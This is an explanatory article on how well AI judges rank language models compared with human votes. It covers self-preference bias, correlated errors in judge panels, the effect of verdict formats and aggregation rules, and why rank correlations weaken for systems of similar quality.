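The judge treats A and B alike in both rows, but B is the better model in one row and A in the other. Leniency towards bad answers helps B more because B has more of them. More prompts would only reproduce the same proportions of scores. Vossler and colleagues prove that such ambiguous cases exist on any scale with three or more levels, no matter how many judges there are.

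They see this as formal support for a common view among practitioners that AI judges work better with two-level scores, such as pass and fail. But a pass rate ignores the difference between an adequate answer and an excellent one. The theorem also shows only that some sets of systems are ambiguous. To find out whether a given ranking is ambiguous, Vossler and colleagues assign probabilities to the ways the judges might err, vary those probabilities, and see whether the order changes. Among the five benchmarks they tested, rankings were robust on GPQA (difficult science questions) and SummEval (summaries), but not on Omni-MATH (mathematics).

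### Judges that favour their relatives

Real judges don't treat all systems alike, most clearly when a model judges its own answers. On 30 September 2026, Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, reported in *Self-Preference of AI Judges* that language models prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. According to Han and Kim, 12 models judged 1,460 English-language contests from 2026 for the analysis, and most also favoured answers from sibling models.

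A strong model that often chooses its own answers may simply be right, so researchers need an independent measure of quality. Arena used human votes. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert ratings of nine models' answers to almost 600 prompts, and found that judges favoured both their own answers and those of related models. Other experiments had weaker controls. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) checked earlier findings of self-preference against a baseline that accounts for the judge's general ability, and only 51% remained statistically significant.

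*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily quality can be mistaken for favouritism. A judge from each of four families of open models compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders. Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. Judged by whether it supported its own family more than the other families, the Qwen judge appeared heavily biased, with a difference of 16 points, while the Yi judge appeared unbiased. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers.

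The better test is to give the same answers to different judges. If the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than the other three judges do, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
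| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families gain, by 6.7 points on average. The effect didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons, although the annotators often disagreed. Familiarity may partly explain the preference. On average, judges gave each token (a word or piece of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated preference by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since something else could make a family's text both more predictable to its judge and more attractive.

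A preference this large can easily reverse a close contest. If the other judges agreed with people that a system wins 45% of its comparisons with a rival, a judge from the system's own family with a lift of 6.7 points would give it 51.7% and rank it above the rival. Awuni and colleagues point out that 6.7 points is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses an AI judge. The two scales measure different things, so this comparison is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. In their own data, a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the two candidates reached a different outcome from the family-balanced panel of four judges in 18.5% of single comparisons. They did not test how often this would change a ranking of whole systems.

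Kinship is only one source of unequal errors. Han and Kim found that judges favor or disfavor particular providers in ways kinship doesn't explain, and JuStRank measures how much a judge's bias varies between systems.

### Errors that a whole panel shares

A panel of judges from many model families can reduce biases that differ from judge to judge, such as a preference for models from the judge's own family, but it does not reduce biases that all the judges share. Suppose that nine judges all overstate model A's win rate by eight points because they favour its style, and that each also has an independent bias, typically about six points in either direction. Averaging their verdicts reduces the independent part to about two points, while the shared part stays at eight.

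Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of their error judges share. Nine models from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their majority answer as correct. If φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

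k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄).

On the main dataset φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. As k grows, the formula approaches 1/φ̄, so even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Across four datasets, established methods for weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

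More recent judges show a similar pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared low-priced models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without a written explanation. On all seven collections that used graded scales, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, while independent errors would have produced a match about 50% of the time.

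Neither study ranks systems. A shared error can change the order of systems only if it affects some systems' ratings more than others'. On six of those seven collections, Jev and all the language models gave lower ratings than people did, but this would not change the order if they lowered every system's ratings equally.

Human votes can also make judges' errors look more alike than they are. Han and Kim examined contests in which three judges from different providers all named a winner. All three disagreed with the human vote in 15.8% of these contests, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. But when a voter has unusual taste, three good judges can all disagree with the vote. Such noise largely averages out over many contests, and when Han and Kim compared whole systems, the three judges shared a wrong conclusion on only one of 23 pairs. Han and Kim also report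 Arena's finding that voters agreed with a unanimous verdict from all 12 judges only 60.6% of the time. That low rate may also reflect disagreement among users, since no judge can match the votes much more often than that when users split 60 to 40.

### Can a ranking allow for unreliable judges?

One reply to these problems is to estimate each judge's reliability along with the ranking. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. If sᵢ is the strength of system i, then

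P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

When γₖ is large, judge k reliably picks the stronger system even if the difference is small. When γₖ is close to zero, its verdicts are little better than chance. If γₖ is 1 for every judge, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

The fitting procedure can estimate the strengths and the γs together, without human labels, because the judges all compare the same systems. The more closely a judge's verdicts follow the common order, the higher its γ, so a judge whose verdicts look random has little influence. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough verdicts, the estimates converge on the true values if the model is correct. In their simulations, the ordinary model's confidence intervals narrowed around biased estimates as data accumulated, while the new model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths about 95% of the time.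 This was a favourable test because the simulated verdicts came from the new model, but the method also improved agreement with human preferences on several public benchmarks.

The method is limited by its assumption that all judges share the same underlying order and differ only in how sharply they distinguish systems along it. Suppose every judge overrates system i, whose true strength is sᵢ, by dᵢ. The probability of each verdict then depends on the sums sᵢ + dᵢ, and the fitting procedure cannot separate quality from shared bias. It reports the sum as the system's strength, with a confidence interval that shrinks as verdicts accumulate. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that γ should be read as a measure of how well a judge distinguishes systems along the learned order, "not as a measure of objective correctness".

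A more detailed statistical model can include a separate preference of each judge for each system. This captures a bias that varies across the panel, such as favouritism towards a judge's own family, but measures it only relative to the other judges. In the analysis by Awuni and colleagues, the preferences for each family must average zero across the panel, so if all four judges overrate Qwen's answers equally, the estimate of Qwen's quality will be too high.

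Estimating reliability without labels can favour the wrong judges. Suppose three judges prefer A to B in 60% of comparisons because they share a taste for its style, while a fourth, like most people, prefers B in 60%. With equal numbers of verdicts from each judge, the model of Xu and colleagues ranks A first and sets the fourth judge's γ close to zero. The verdicts would be the same if the three judges were right and the fourth were wrong, so more verdicts from the same panel could not distinguish the two cases. Human votes on some of the same comparisons could.

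## How closely do judges match people at each level in measured data?

To find out how far judges' errors distort real rankings, researchers need human judgments of the same systems. Gera and colleagues took theirs from Chatbot Arena and compared its ranking with those of 48 judge set-ups. Eight of these are reward models. The other 40 combine ten general-purpose language models with four ways of asking for a verdict:

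- a score from 0 to 100
- one of five ratings, from "very bad" to "very good"
- a yes-or-no question about whether the answer is good, where the score is the probability that the model gives to "yes"
- a comparison with the answer of one fixed opponent, an early version of GPT-4, with five possible verdicts from much worse to much better

The 500 prompts come from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. The human ranking uses about 300,000 votes on difficult English prompts and covers 59 of the 63 systems.

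Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, matched people most closely, with a τ of 0.83, when it gave each answer one of the five ratings. It ranked about 148 of the 1,711 possible pairs of the 59 systems (9%) in the opposite order from people. The worst set-up had a τ of 0.36 and reversed about 32% of the pairs.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.82, about the same as the best result from Llama-3.1-405B, which is roughly 50 times larger. Two other reward models of that size scored 0.80 and 0.79, though one with 7 billion parameters scored only 0.64. Developers train these models to choose between single answers, so instance-level training can still produce a good judge of whole systems.

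The verdict format mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The table shows τ for five of the language models, using rankings from the Bradley–Terry model.

| Judge | Score from 0 to 100 | Five ratings | Yes or no | Fixed opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
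| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

On average, the two formats that ask for a rating of a single answer did significantly better than the other two. But the best format varied by judge, as GPT-4o did best with comparisons and the small Llama model did best with the yes-or-no question.

The aggregation rule made no significant difference overall, but it can matter for a particular judge. When Gera and colleagues averaged Mistral Large's yes-or-no scores instead of using the Bradley–Terry model, τ rose from 0.37 to 0.73. Such scores tend to lie very close to 0 or 1, so two answers often differ by a tiny amount. The Bradley–Terry model counts each tiny difference as a full win, but such a difference barely changes an average.

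### Decisiveness and bias

Gera and colleagues also compared win rates for 968 pairs of systems. When people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, a judge based on Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. They call this tendency decisiveness and measure it with a single number, α. If a system's win rate among people is w, the judge's win rate is roughly F(w), where F is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with both parameters equal to α.

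At α = 1, the judge's win rates equal the human ones. At α = 2, a human win rate of 60% becomes 65%, and 80% becomes 90%. At α = 5, which is typical of the larger models when they choose among five ratings, the same human win rates become 73% and 98%. When α is below 1, the judge's win rates are closer to 50% than the human ones, as they are when a judge makes random errors.

Random errors can't explain win rates that are too extreme. One possible explanation is that human win rates are unusually close to one half because they combine the votes of people with different tastes. Another is that judges use shortcuts to recognise answers from strong systems. Gera and colleagues note that decisiveness varies widely between judges, which supports the second explanation, but they don't consider the question settled. They also leave ties out of the win rates, which may contribute. A judge with only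 five possible ratings declares many ties, so the comparisons that remain are probably the clearer ones.

Decisiveness can greatly exaggerate the gap between two systems, but it doesn't change their order, because F always rises with w. It even helps when there are few prompts, since a wider gap is easier to detect. Across the 48 set-ups, α correlated with τ at 0.55, while the squared error of a judge's win rates correlated with τ at only −0.19.

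Bias towards particular systems does more harm. For each system i, the bias of a judge is the average, over all opponents j, of

(judge's win rate of i against j) − F(human win rate of i against j).

Using F removes the effect of decisiveness, which would otherwise look like a bias in favour of strong systems and against weak ones. The standard deviation of the remaining bias across systems, δ, ranged from 0.06 to 0.14. The correlation between δ and τ was −0.56, so judges whose bias varied more between systems tended to produce worse rankings.

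The two traits are almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07. Together they would account for about 58% of the variation in τ in a simple linear model. But calculating either one requires the human win rates, so they can't help anyone choose a judge without human data. A low δ alone also isn't enough for a high τ. Llama-3.1-8B with the yes-or-no question had the lowest δ, but its α was only 0.60 and its τ was a middling 0.74.

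Most judges shared some biases. They overrated Athene-70B, an open chat model, so much that many ranked it first. They underrated a 2023 version of GPT-4, which people ranked 27th but the judges gave a median rank of 38. A panel of these judges would make the same mistakes. Self-preference was less consistent. Of the 20 set-ups in which a judge rated its own model's answers, only four showed a significant preference for them, and three of those four used Llama-3-70B.

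The study's main weakness is that people and judges never assessed the same answers. Gera and colleagues used Chatbot Arena data that contain votes and system names but no prompts or answers, so they had to collect the judges' scores on other prompts. They therefore can't calculate how often these judges match people on single answers. A difference between the two rankings could also come from the prompts instead of the judge. Arena Hard was designed to resemble the prompts behind the human ranking, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

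The choice of prompts can make a large difference to how closely a judge's ranking of systems matches people's. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 12 language models judge the same 18 systems on Arena Hard and on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, and compared the results with the Chatbot Arena ranking. When Qwen2.5-72B compared pairs of answers, its τ was 0.69 on Arena Hard and 0.32 on AlpacaEval. GPT-4o's τ varied much less, at 0.80 and 0.75.

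### The effect of adding up the verdicts

Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on single answers. A common test is RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the better of two answers. Gera and colleagues found only a loose relation between RewardBench accuracy and τ. The two tests use different prompts, answers and human labels, and the judges received slightly different instructions, any of which could explain the mismatch. Another possible explanation is that some reward models are overfitted to RewardBench, since their developers want to do well on it.

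Gao and colleagues separated the effect of aggregation from the rest by ranking their 12 judges in three ways.

| Way of ranking the judges | Human reference | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | Chatbot Arena ranking of 18 systems | Match between two rankings of systems |
| Single preferences | Human choices between two answers | Share of choices that the judge predicts |
| Aggregated preferences | The same human choices, turned into a ranking | Match between two rankings of systems |

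The last two comparisons use the same prompts, answers and human choices from AlpacaFarm, a collection of human preferences between answers from 22 systems. The aggregated version compares two rankings of the systems, one from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the human choices and the other from a model fitted to the judge's verdicts.

The order of the judges changed substantially between single and aggregated preferences. Nothing else differs between the two, so aggregating the verdicts must be responsible. The order from aggregated preferences was very similar to the leaderboard order, even though those two use different systems and prompts. A developer who chooses a leaderboard judge by its accuracy on single answers could therefore pick the wrong one, even if the data match the intended use perfectly. With only 12 judges, chance may explain some of the change in order, but it is a poor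 explanation for the close match between the two system-level orders.

Single-answer tests also differ in how well they predict judges' ability to rank systems. LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human labels, has one part with natural answers and one with answers designed to mislead judges. Ordering the judges by their performance on the natural part gave a closer match to their order by skill at ranking systems. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because the misleading answers don't come from real systems.

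### Scores, comparisons and averages

Gao and colleagues then varied the format and the aggregation rule separately. The table shows τ between the judges' rankings on Arena Hard and the Chatbot Arena ranking. "Wins" means they converted scores into wins and fitted a Bradley–Terry model. They also used this model for all the comparisons.

| Format and aggregation | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3.1-70B | Mixtral-8x7B |
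|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, averaged | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Scores, turned into wins | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| All pairs, two possible verdicts | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| All pairs, five possible verdicts | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Fixed opponent, two possible verdicts | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Fixed opponent, five possible verdicts | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

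The strong OpenAI models do well with almost any method, but Llama-3.1-70B's results depend heavily on which one is used. It reverses the human order of 40 of the 153 pairs of systems with averaged scores, but only 14 with direct comparisons, which puts it level with GPT-4o.

Gao and colleagues trace the poor results from averaging to smaller open models that give nearly every answer a similar score, so the systems' averages hardly differ. Counting the higher-scoring answer to each prompt as a win preserves the slight differences between answers. On AlpacaEval, this raised Llama-3.1-70B's agreement with people from 0.40 to 0.73. It isn't dependable, however, because it made the ranking Mixtral produced on Arena Hard much worse.

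These results conflict less than they seem to with JuStRank, where scores beat comparisons and the aggregation rule hardly mattered. JuStRank's only comparison format used a fixed opponent and five possible verdicts, a combination that was also among the weakest for three of the four judges in the table. Both studies show that it is a poor default, although Arena Hard's own leaderboard uses it. Simple comparisons with two possible verdicts, which JuStRank didn't test, were much more reliable.

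Comparing every pair of 18 systems on 500 prompts, in both orders of presentation, takes 153,000 verdicts, while scoring each response once takes 9,000. When Gao and colleagues limited comparisons to the same number of verdicts as scores, some open models still ranked systems better by comparing responses than by scoring them. Within that limit, using more prompts worked better than making more comparisons per prompt. Comparing each system with one fixed opponent also reduces the number of verdicts, and for most strong judges it gave results close to those from all pairs. A weaker opponent produced a better ranking than a stronger one for most strong judges.

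### Five judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim avoided the main weakness of JuStRank by showing judges the same answers that Chatbot Arena users had voted on in 2025. The answers came from nine systems. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and Han and Kim counted a tie if the judge chose a different system after the swap.

Before collecting the verdicts, they registered a prediction, based on the usual reading of earlier work, that the median κ would be below 0.6 and the median τ above 0.8. The median κ was below 0.6 as predicted, but the median τ was only 0.67.

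| Judge | κ with single votes | Matches with the vote when the judge names a winner | τ with the human ranking | Pairs of systems reversed, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | about 70% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | about 69% | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | about 64% | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | about 63% | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | about 54% | 0.17 | 15 |

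The percentages are estimates from each judge's κ and tie rate, on the assumption that the left and right answers win equally often.

The best two judges agree with people on only about seven in ten decided contests, but they put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as people do. Luna's ranking is close to useless. Leaving Luna out raises the median τ to 0.78, which is still below the registered threshold. A majority vote of all five judges also reaches 0.78, so the panel does worse than its two best members.

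Some of the reversed pairs may not be judge errors, because the human ranking is uncertain too. The 33 pairs that met in the data each had about 120 contests, and for 10 of them the votes didn't establish a significant winner. On the other 23, Flash-Lite and Haiku each got only one wrong.

The judges with higher κ also produced better rankings, so κ was a good guide to which of these five judges to use, even though its low values would have led many readers to reject them all. This is consistent with the AlpacaFarm results, because the judges here are few and very unequal. One is barely better than chance, so it was almost certain to come last at both the instance level and the system level.

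Opus and Sonnet are larger and more expensive than Haiku but agreed less with voters, with lower κ and τ. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a judge with a lower τ could be better at judging correctness, since a vote only records what one user liked.

### Why nine systems are too few

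A τ of 0.67 could come from random errors or from favouritism. To test whether the two could be told apart from the rankings, Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie rates and agreement with votes as the real ones, but with disagreements placed at random. For every judge, the real τ fell within the range that contained 95% of the simulated values.

Even so, the real errors may not be random. With nine systems, a few reversed pairs change τ so much that random errors alone produce a wide range of values, and the τ of a judge that strongly favours certain systems can easily fall within that range. Luna matches votes only slightly more often than a coin flip would, so random errors alone could put most of its ranking out of order.

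A more direct test compares the scores judges and voters give each provider's systems. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each judge scored those systems than voters did, counting a win as 100% and a tie as 50%.

| Judge | Google | OpenAI | Alibaba | Mistral | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.5 | +12.5 | −6.2 | −10.5 | −11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −3.2 | −6.6 | −10.4 |
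| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −16.9 | −15.4 | +7.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −19.0 | −15.9 | +10.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −11.4 | −7.4 | −14.5 | −12.5 | +24.5 |

These differences are too regular to be random. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favour their own provider's systems, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, scores Anthropic's systems lower than people do. Luna, from OpenAI, strongly favours Anthropic's systems. All five judges score the Alibaba and Mistral systems lower than people do.

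The two best rankings came from judges with large preferences, Flash-Lite and Haiku. In the human ranking, Google and OpenAI systems hold the top four places and Anthropic systems hold the bottom three. These two judges raise the systems at the top and lower those at the bottom, so their preferences mostly exaggerate the human order. Luna does the opposite. The Opus and Sonnet judges raise Anthropic's systems just enough to move Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth.

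The damage from a preference thus depends on its direction as well as its size, so the same two judges might do worse on a new set of systems in which Anthropic's were the best. Han and Kim report raw differences, without the correction for decisiveness that JuStRank uses, so some of Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google may be decisiveness.

### Checking a conclusion with a second judge

Researchers without human labels often repeat a comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs with a clear human winner, using the three cheaper judges. They counted a judge's result for a pair as a conclusion if the win rate differed significantly from 50%, and they counted a conclusion as confirmed if two judges gave the same one.

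| Judges | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna and Haiku | 8 | 7 |
| Luna and Flash-Lite | 8 | 7 |

On average, the share of correct conclusions rose from 80% with a single judge to 90% when a second judge confirmed the conclusion, as Han and Kim had predicted. But the whole gain came from removing Luna's wrong conclusions. A researcher who started with Luna and checked its conclusions with Haiku would discard six of its seven wrong conclusions and keep all seven right ones.

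The same check would hurt a researcher who started with Haiku. It would discard 15 correct conclusions and keep the only wrong one, because Luna gets that pair wrong too. Checking Haiku with Flash-Lite would change nothing, since they agree on all 23 pairs, including the wrong one.

Without human votes, the researcher can't tell which of these situations applies, even if the judge is consistent. Opus chose the same system or declared a tie in both orders in 89% of contests, compared with 83% for Haiku, but Haiku's ranking was much closer to the human one.

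These results depend heavily on one weak judge, Luna. Han and Kim ran it with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering, so Luna's result may reflect the setting more than the model. They also dropped a sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models. The finding that rankings from different judges can differ widely still holds, but both problems make 0.67 a poor estimate of what a typical judge achieves.

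### How much of a low κ is the judge's fault?

Disagreement among users limits how often even an ideal judge can match single votes. If 70% of users preferred the same answer in every contest, an ideal judge would match 70% of votes, giving a κ of 0.40 with balanced outcomes and no ties. Flash-Lite's match rate is about that high, so its κ of 0.30 might reflect mostly user disagreement, or a mixture of that and its own errors. A second vote on some contests would have helped separate the two.

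Agreement is much higher when there is a right answer. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), 54 language models and three trained annotators compared 1,994 answers with reference answers and marked them as right, partly right or wrong. The annotators agreed with one another at a κ of 0.80. Half of the models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, or slightly better. The low κ on Chatbot Arena is therefore specific to open-ended requests on which people themselves have different preferences, rather than a general property of AI judges.

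### Law exams and advertising ideas

High agreement between rankings can also come from comparing judges with other judges. In *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini graded 12 systems on German law exam cases, which require long written solutions. Five other judges then ranked the same systems, and their rankings correlated with the original at 0.92 to 0.97 (Spearman's ρ). Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r applied to ranks, and it is usually higher than τ for the same rankings.

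These figures measure agreement among AI judges, which may share errors. To check the judges against people, legal experts graded 45 solutions, 30 by people (some with AI help) and 15 by AI systems. Three experts graded each solution without knowing its origin. Fifteen AI solutions are far too few for a human ranking of 12 systems, but the grades can be used to test agreement on single solutions.

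Nagl and colleagues tested how many of the five experts each judge could replace, based on how closely the judge and the expert each agreed with the remaining experts. A judge passed if it could replace at least half of the five. On human solutions, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 passed by replacing three experts each, and the other four judges failed. All six judges did worse on the AI solutions, which the benchmark ranks, and GPT-5.4-mini could replace none of the experts.

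The test is demanding and the sample is small. A difference of one expert changes the result by 20 percentage points, and even the two passes are statistically uncertain. The experts also disagreed widely, with the highest and lowest grades for a solution differing by an average of 24 points out of 100. Still, the judges' near-perfect agreement on the ranking would not have revealed that they did worse on AI solutions.

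In other fields, even the judges' rankings of models differ from people's. In *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), 678 advertising and marketing professionals compared ideas from 16 models for 100 brands. Three AI judges, each given three sets of instructions, compared the same 11,012 pairs of answers. Across three types of task, Spearman's ρ between the judges' rankings and the human rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.63.

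The models were very close, however. People preferred the best one to the worst only about 61% of the time. Each pair of models also received only about 30 votes per type of task, so the human rankings are uncertain and even an excellent judge might not match them well. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement, because with one set of instructions, all three judges often put OpenAI's o3 near the top, while the professionals placed it near the middle. Bhat and colleagues link this to instructions that reward clarity and structure, and conclude that AI judges should not replace experts in ranking models for creative work.

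### Do judges rank models almost as people do?

The best judges can rank systems much as people do when the requests are general chat and the systems differ widely in quality. In both JuStRank and the study by Han and Kim, the best judges put more than 90% of pairs of systems in the human order. These results are partly a product of selection. JuStRank's τ of 0.83 is the highest from more than 100 combinations of judge, format and aggregation rule, and nobody could have identified that combination without the human ranking. The average τ for JuStRank's language-model judges was between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the format. Someone who picked one of those set-ups at random should expect it to reverse about one pair in seven, compared with one in eleven or twelve for the best combination.

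That average may overstate agreement for many uses. It covers 59 systems, including old and weak ones that almost any judge can place correctly, and Gao and colleagues found that agreement drops sharply when the systems are close in quality. A judge may rank systems well when the judge, the field or the group of leading models is new, but someone still has to check the ranking against human votes.

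## Does a high rank correlation hold for models of similar quality?

Kendall's τ gives every pair of systems the same weight, whether the two are close or far apart in quality. Nearly any judge can tell a weak model from a strong one, so a list that mixes old, small and leading models contains many easy pairs, which can produce a high τ on their own.

Ten systems form 45 pairs. If a judge orders the ten pairs among the five best systems by coin flip and every other pair correctly, it gets 35 pairs right for certain and, on average, five of the other ten. Its expected τ is (40 − 5)/45, or about 0.78, but its expected τ on the five best systems alone is zero. Those ten pairs are the ones that matter to a buyer looking for the best model or a developer checking whether a new version beats its rivals.

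Adding weak systems makes the figure look better still. If a judge orders k of n systems at random and gets every other pair right, its expected τ is

1 − k(k − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

With k = 5, that is 0.78 for 10 systems, 0.95 for 20 and 0.99 for 59, the number of systems in JuStRank's comparison with human votes. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) likewise warns that, for search engines, a larger and more varied set of systems can inflate the correlation even if the judge has trouble telling the best ones apart.

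### A correlation for close pairs only

Gao and colleagues tested this on the 18 chat models that they ranked with AI judges. They chose a threshold u and counted only pairs of systems whose Chatbot Arena ratings differ by at most u. Let Cᵤ be the number of these pairs that judge and people order alike, and Dᵤ the number they order differently. Without ties,

τᵤ = (Cᵤ − Dᵤ) / (Cᵤ + Dᵤ).

They also left out every pair of systems whose 95% confidence intervals overlap in the human ratings. For such a pair, the votes don't clearly show which system people prefer, so the human order may be due to chance, and even a perfect judge might match it only half the time. If those pairs were included, a low τᵤ could mean either a bad judge or too few votes.

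As u shrank, τᵤ fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge and the AlpacaEval prompts, τ over all pairs was between 0.70 and 0.75 with most verdict formats, but it was about 0.25 lower on pairs with ratings about 40 points apart. On Arena's scale, a 40-point lead means that the stronger system wins about 56% of votes. GPT-4o reversed roughly one in four of these close pairs, compared with one in seven or eight overall.

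The size of the drop is uncertain. Eighteen systems form 153 pairs, so the strictest threshold, which keeps 5% of them, leaves about eight. One more reversal among eight pairs lowers τᵤ by 0.25. All the judges were also tested on the same few pairs, so a drop in nearly every judge is weaker evidence than it would be if each had been tested on different pairs. But the test may understate the problem for some users, because developers often use these rankings to compare versions of a model fine-tuned from the same base, and such versions can be closer in quality than any of the pairs kept.

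### The same problem in translation and summaries

This weakness predates AI judges. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) reports that in the 2019 WMT translation contest, the leading metrics had correlations with human ratings as high as 0.9 over a large set of systems. The correlations were much lower over the few best systems, and some were negative over the best four. Four systems are too few for a stable correlation, but the paper also shows that a handful of outlying systems can change the conclusion about whether a metric is good. Pearson's r is especially sensitive to outliers because a system far below the rest contributes heavily to the sums in the formula.

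Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) devised the restricted correlation that Gao and colleagues later adapted. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, they studied ROUGE, which scores a summary by the words it shares with a human-written one. They surveyed papers on new summarisation systems and found an average reported improvement of 0.5 ROUGE points, so they calculated τ only over pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart.

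| Pairs of systems | τ on SummEval (16 systems) | τ on REALSumm (25 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart | 0.08 | 0.00 |

A typical published improvement was therefore almost no help in predicting which system people would prefer. BERTScore did better, but its τ on SummEval fell from 0.77 to 0.42 on the 20% of pairs with the closest scores.

Some of this fall comes from uncertainty in the human rankings. People had rated only 100 summaries per system, and Deutsch and colleagues estimate that human rankings from two such samples would correlate with a τ of only 0.80 to 0.85. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they kept the pairs that people couldn't separate. They call their figures the best available estimates and doubt that anyone could reach a definite conclusion from so few pairs.

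The two studies also define a close pair differently. Gao and colleagues use the gap in human ratings, which tests whether a judge detects a small difference that people see. Deutsch and colleagues use the gap in the metric's scores, which is more useful to someone reading a leaderboard who sees a small lead in the judge's scores and wants to know whether people would agree.

### The best search engines

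In search evaluation, AI judges decide whether a passage is relevant to a query. The organisers of a 2024 contest at TREC, a yearly conference on search, compared human judgments with those of an AI tool called Umbrela. The two resulting rankings of 75 entries had a τ of 0.89, and the organisers concluded that the tool could replace human assessors. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) recalculated τ for the entries that people ranked highest.

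| Entries | τ | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

People ranked Umbrela's top entry fifth, and Umbrela ranked people's top entry sixth. People had judged only 27 queries, so noise in the human ranking may explain some of these reversals, as Clarke and Dietz acknowledge. But a τ of 0.89 over all entries doesn't show how well Umbrela orders the best ones, and anyone who uses Umbrela to show that a new search method beats the best existing one needs to know that.

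Some correlation measures give more weight to the top of the ranking. One of them, τ_AP, uses the share of the systems above each system in the judge's list that people also rank above it. It is twice the average of these shares, minus one, leaving out the first system. For the judge that orders the five best of ten systems by coin flip, the expected τ_AP is 0.56. If the coin flips affected the five worst systems instead, it would be 0.86. The expected τ is 0.78 in both cases. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI and human relevance labels on another collection and found much lower values for top-weighted measures than for τ. People and the AI judge labelled different queries there, which may explain part of the disagreement among closely matched systems.

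### Ten runs of the same judge

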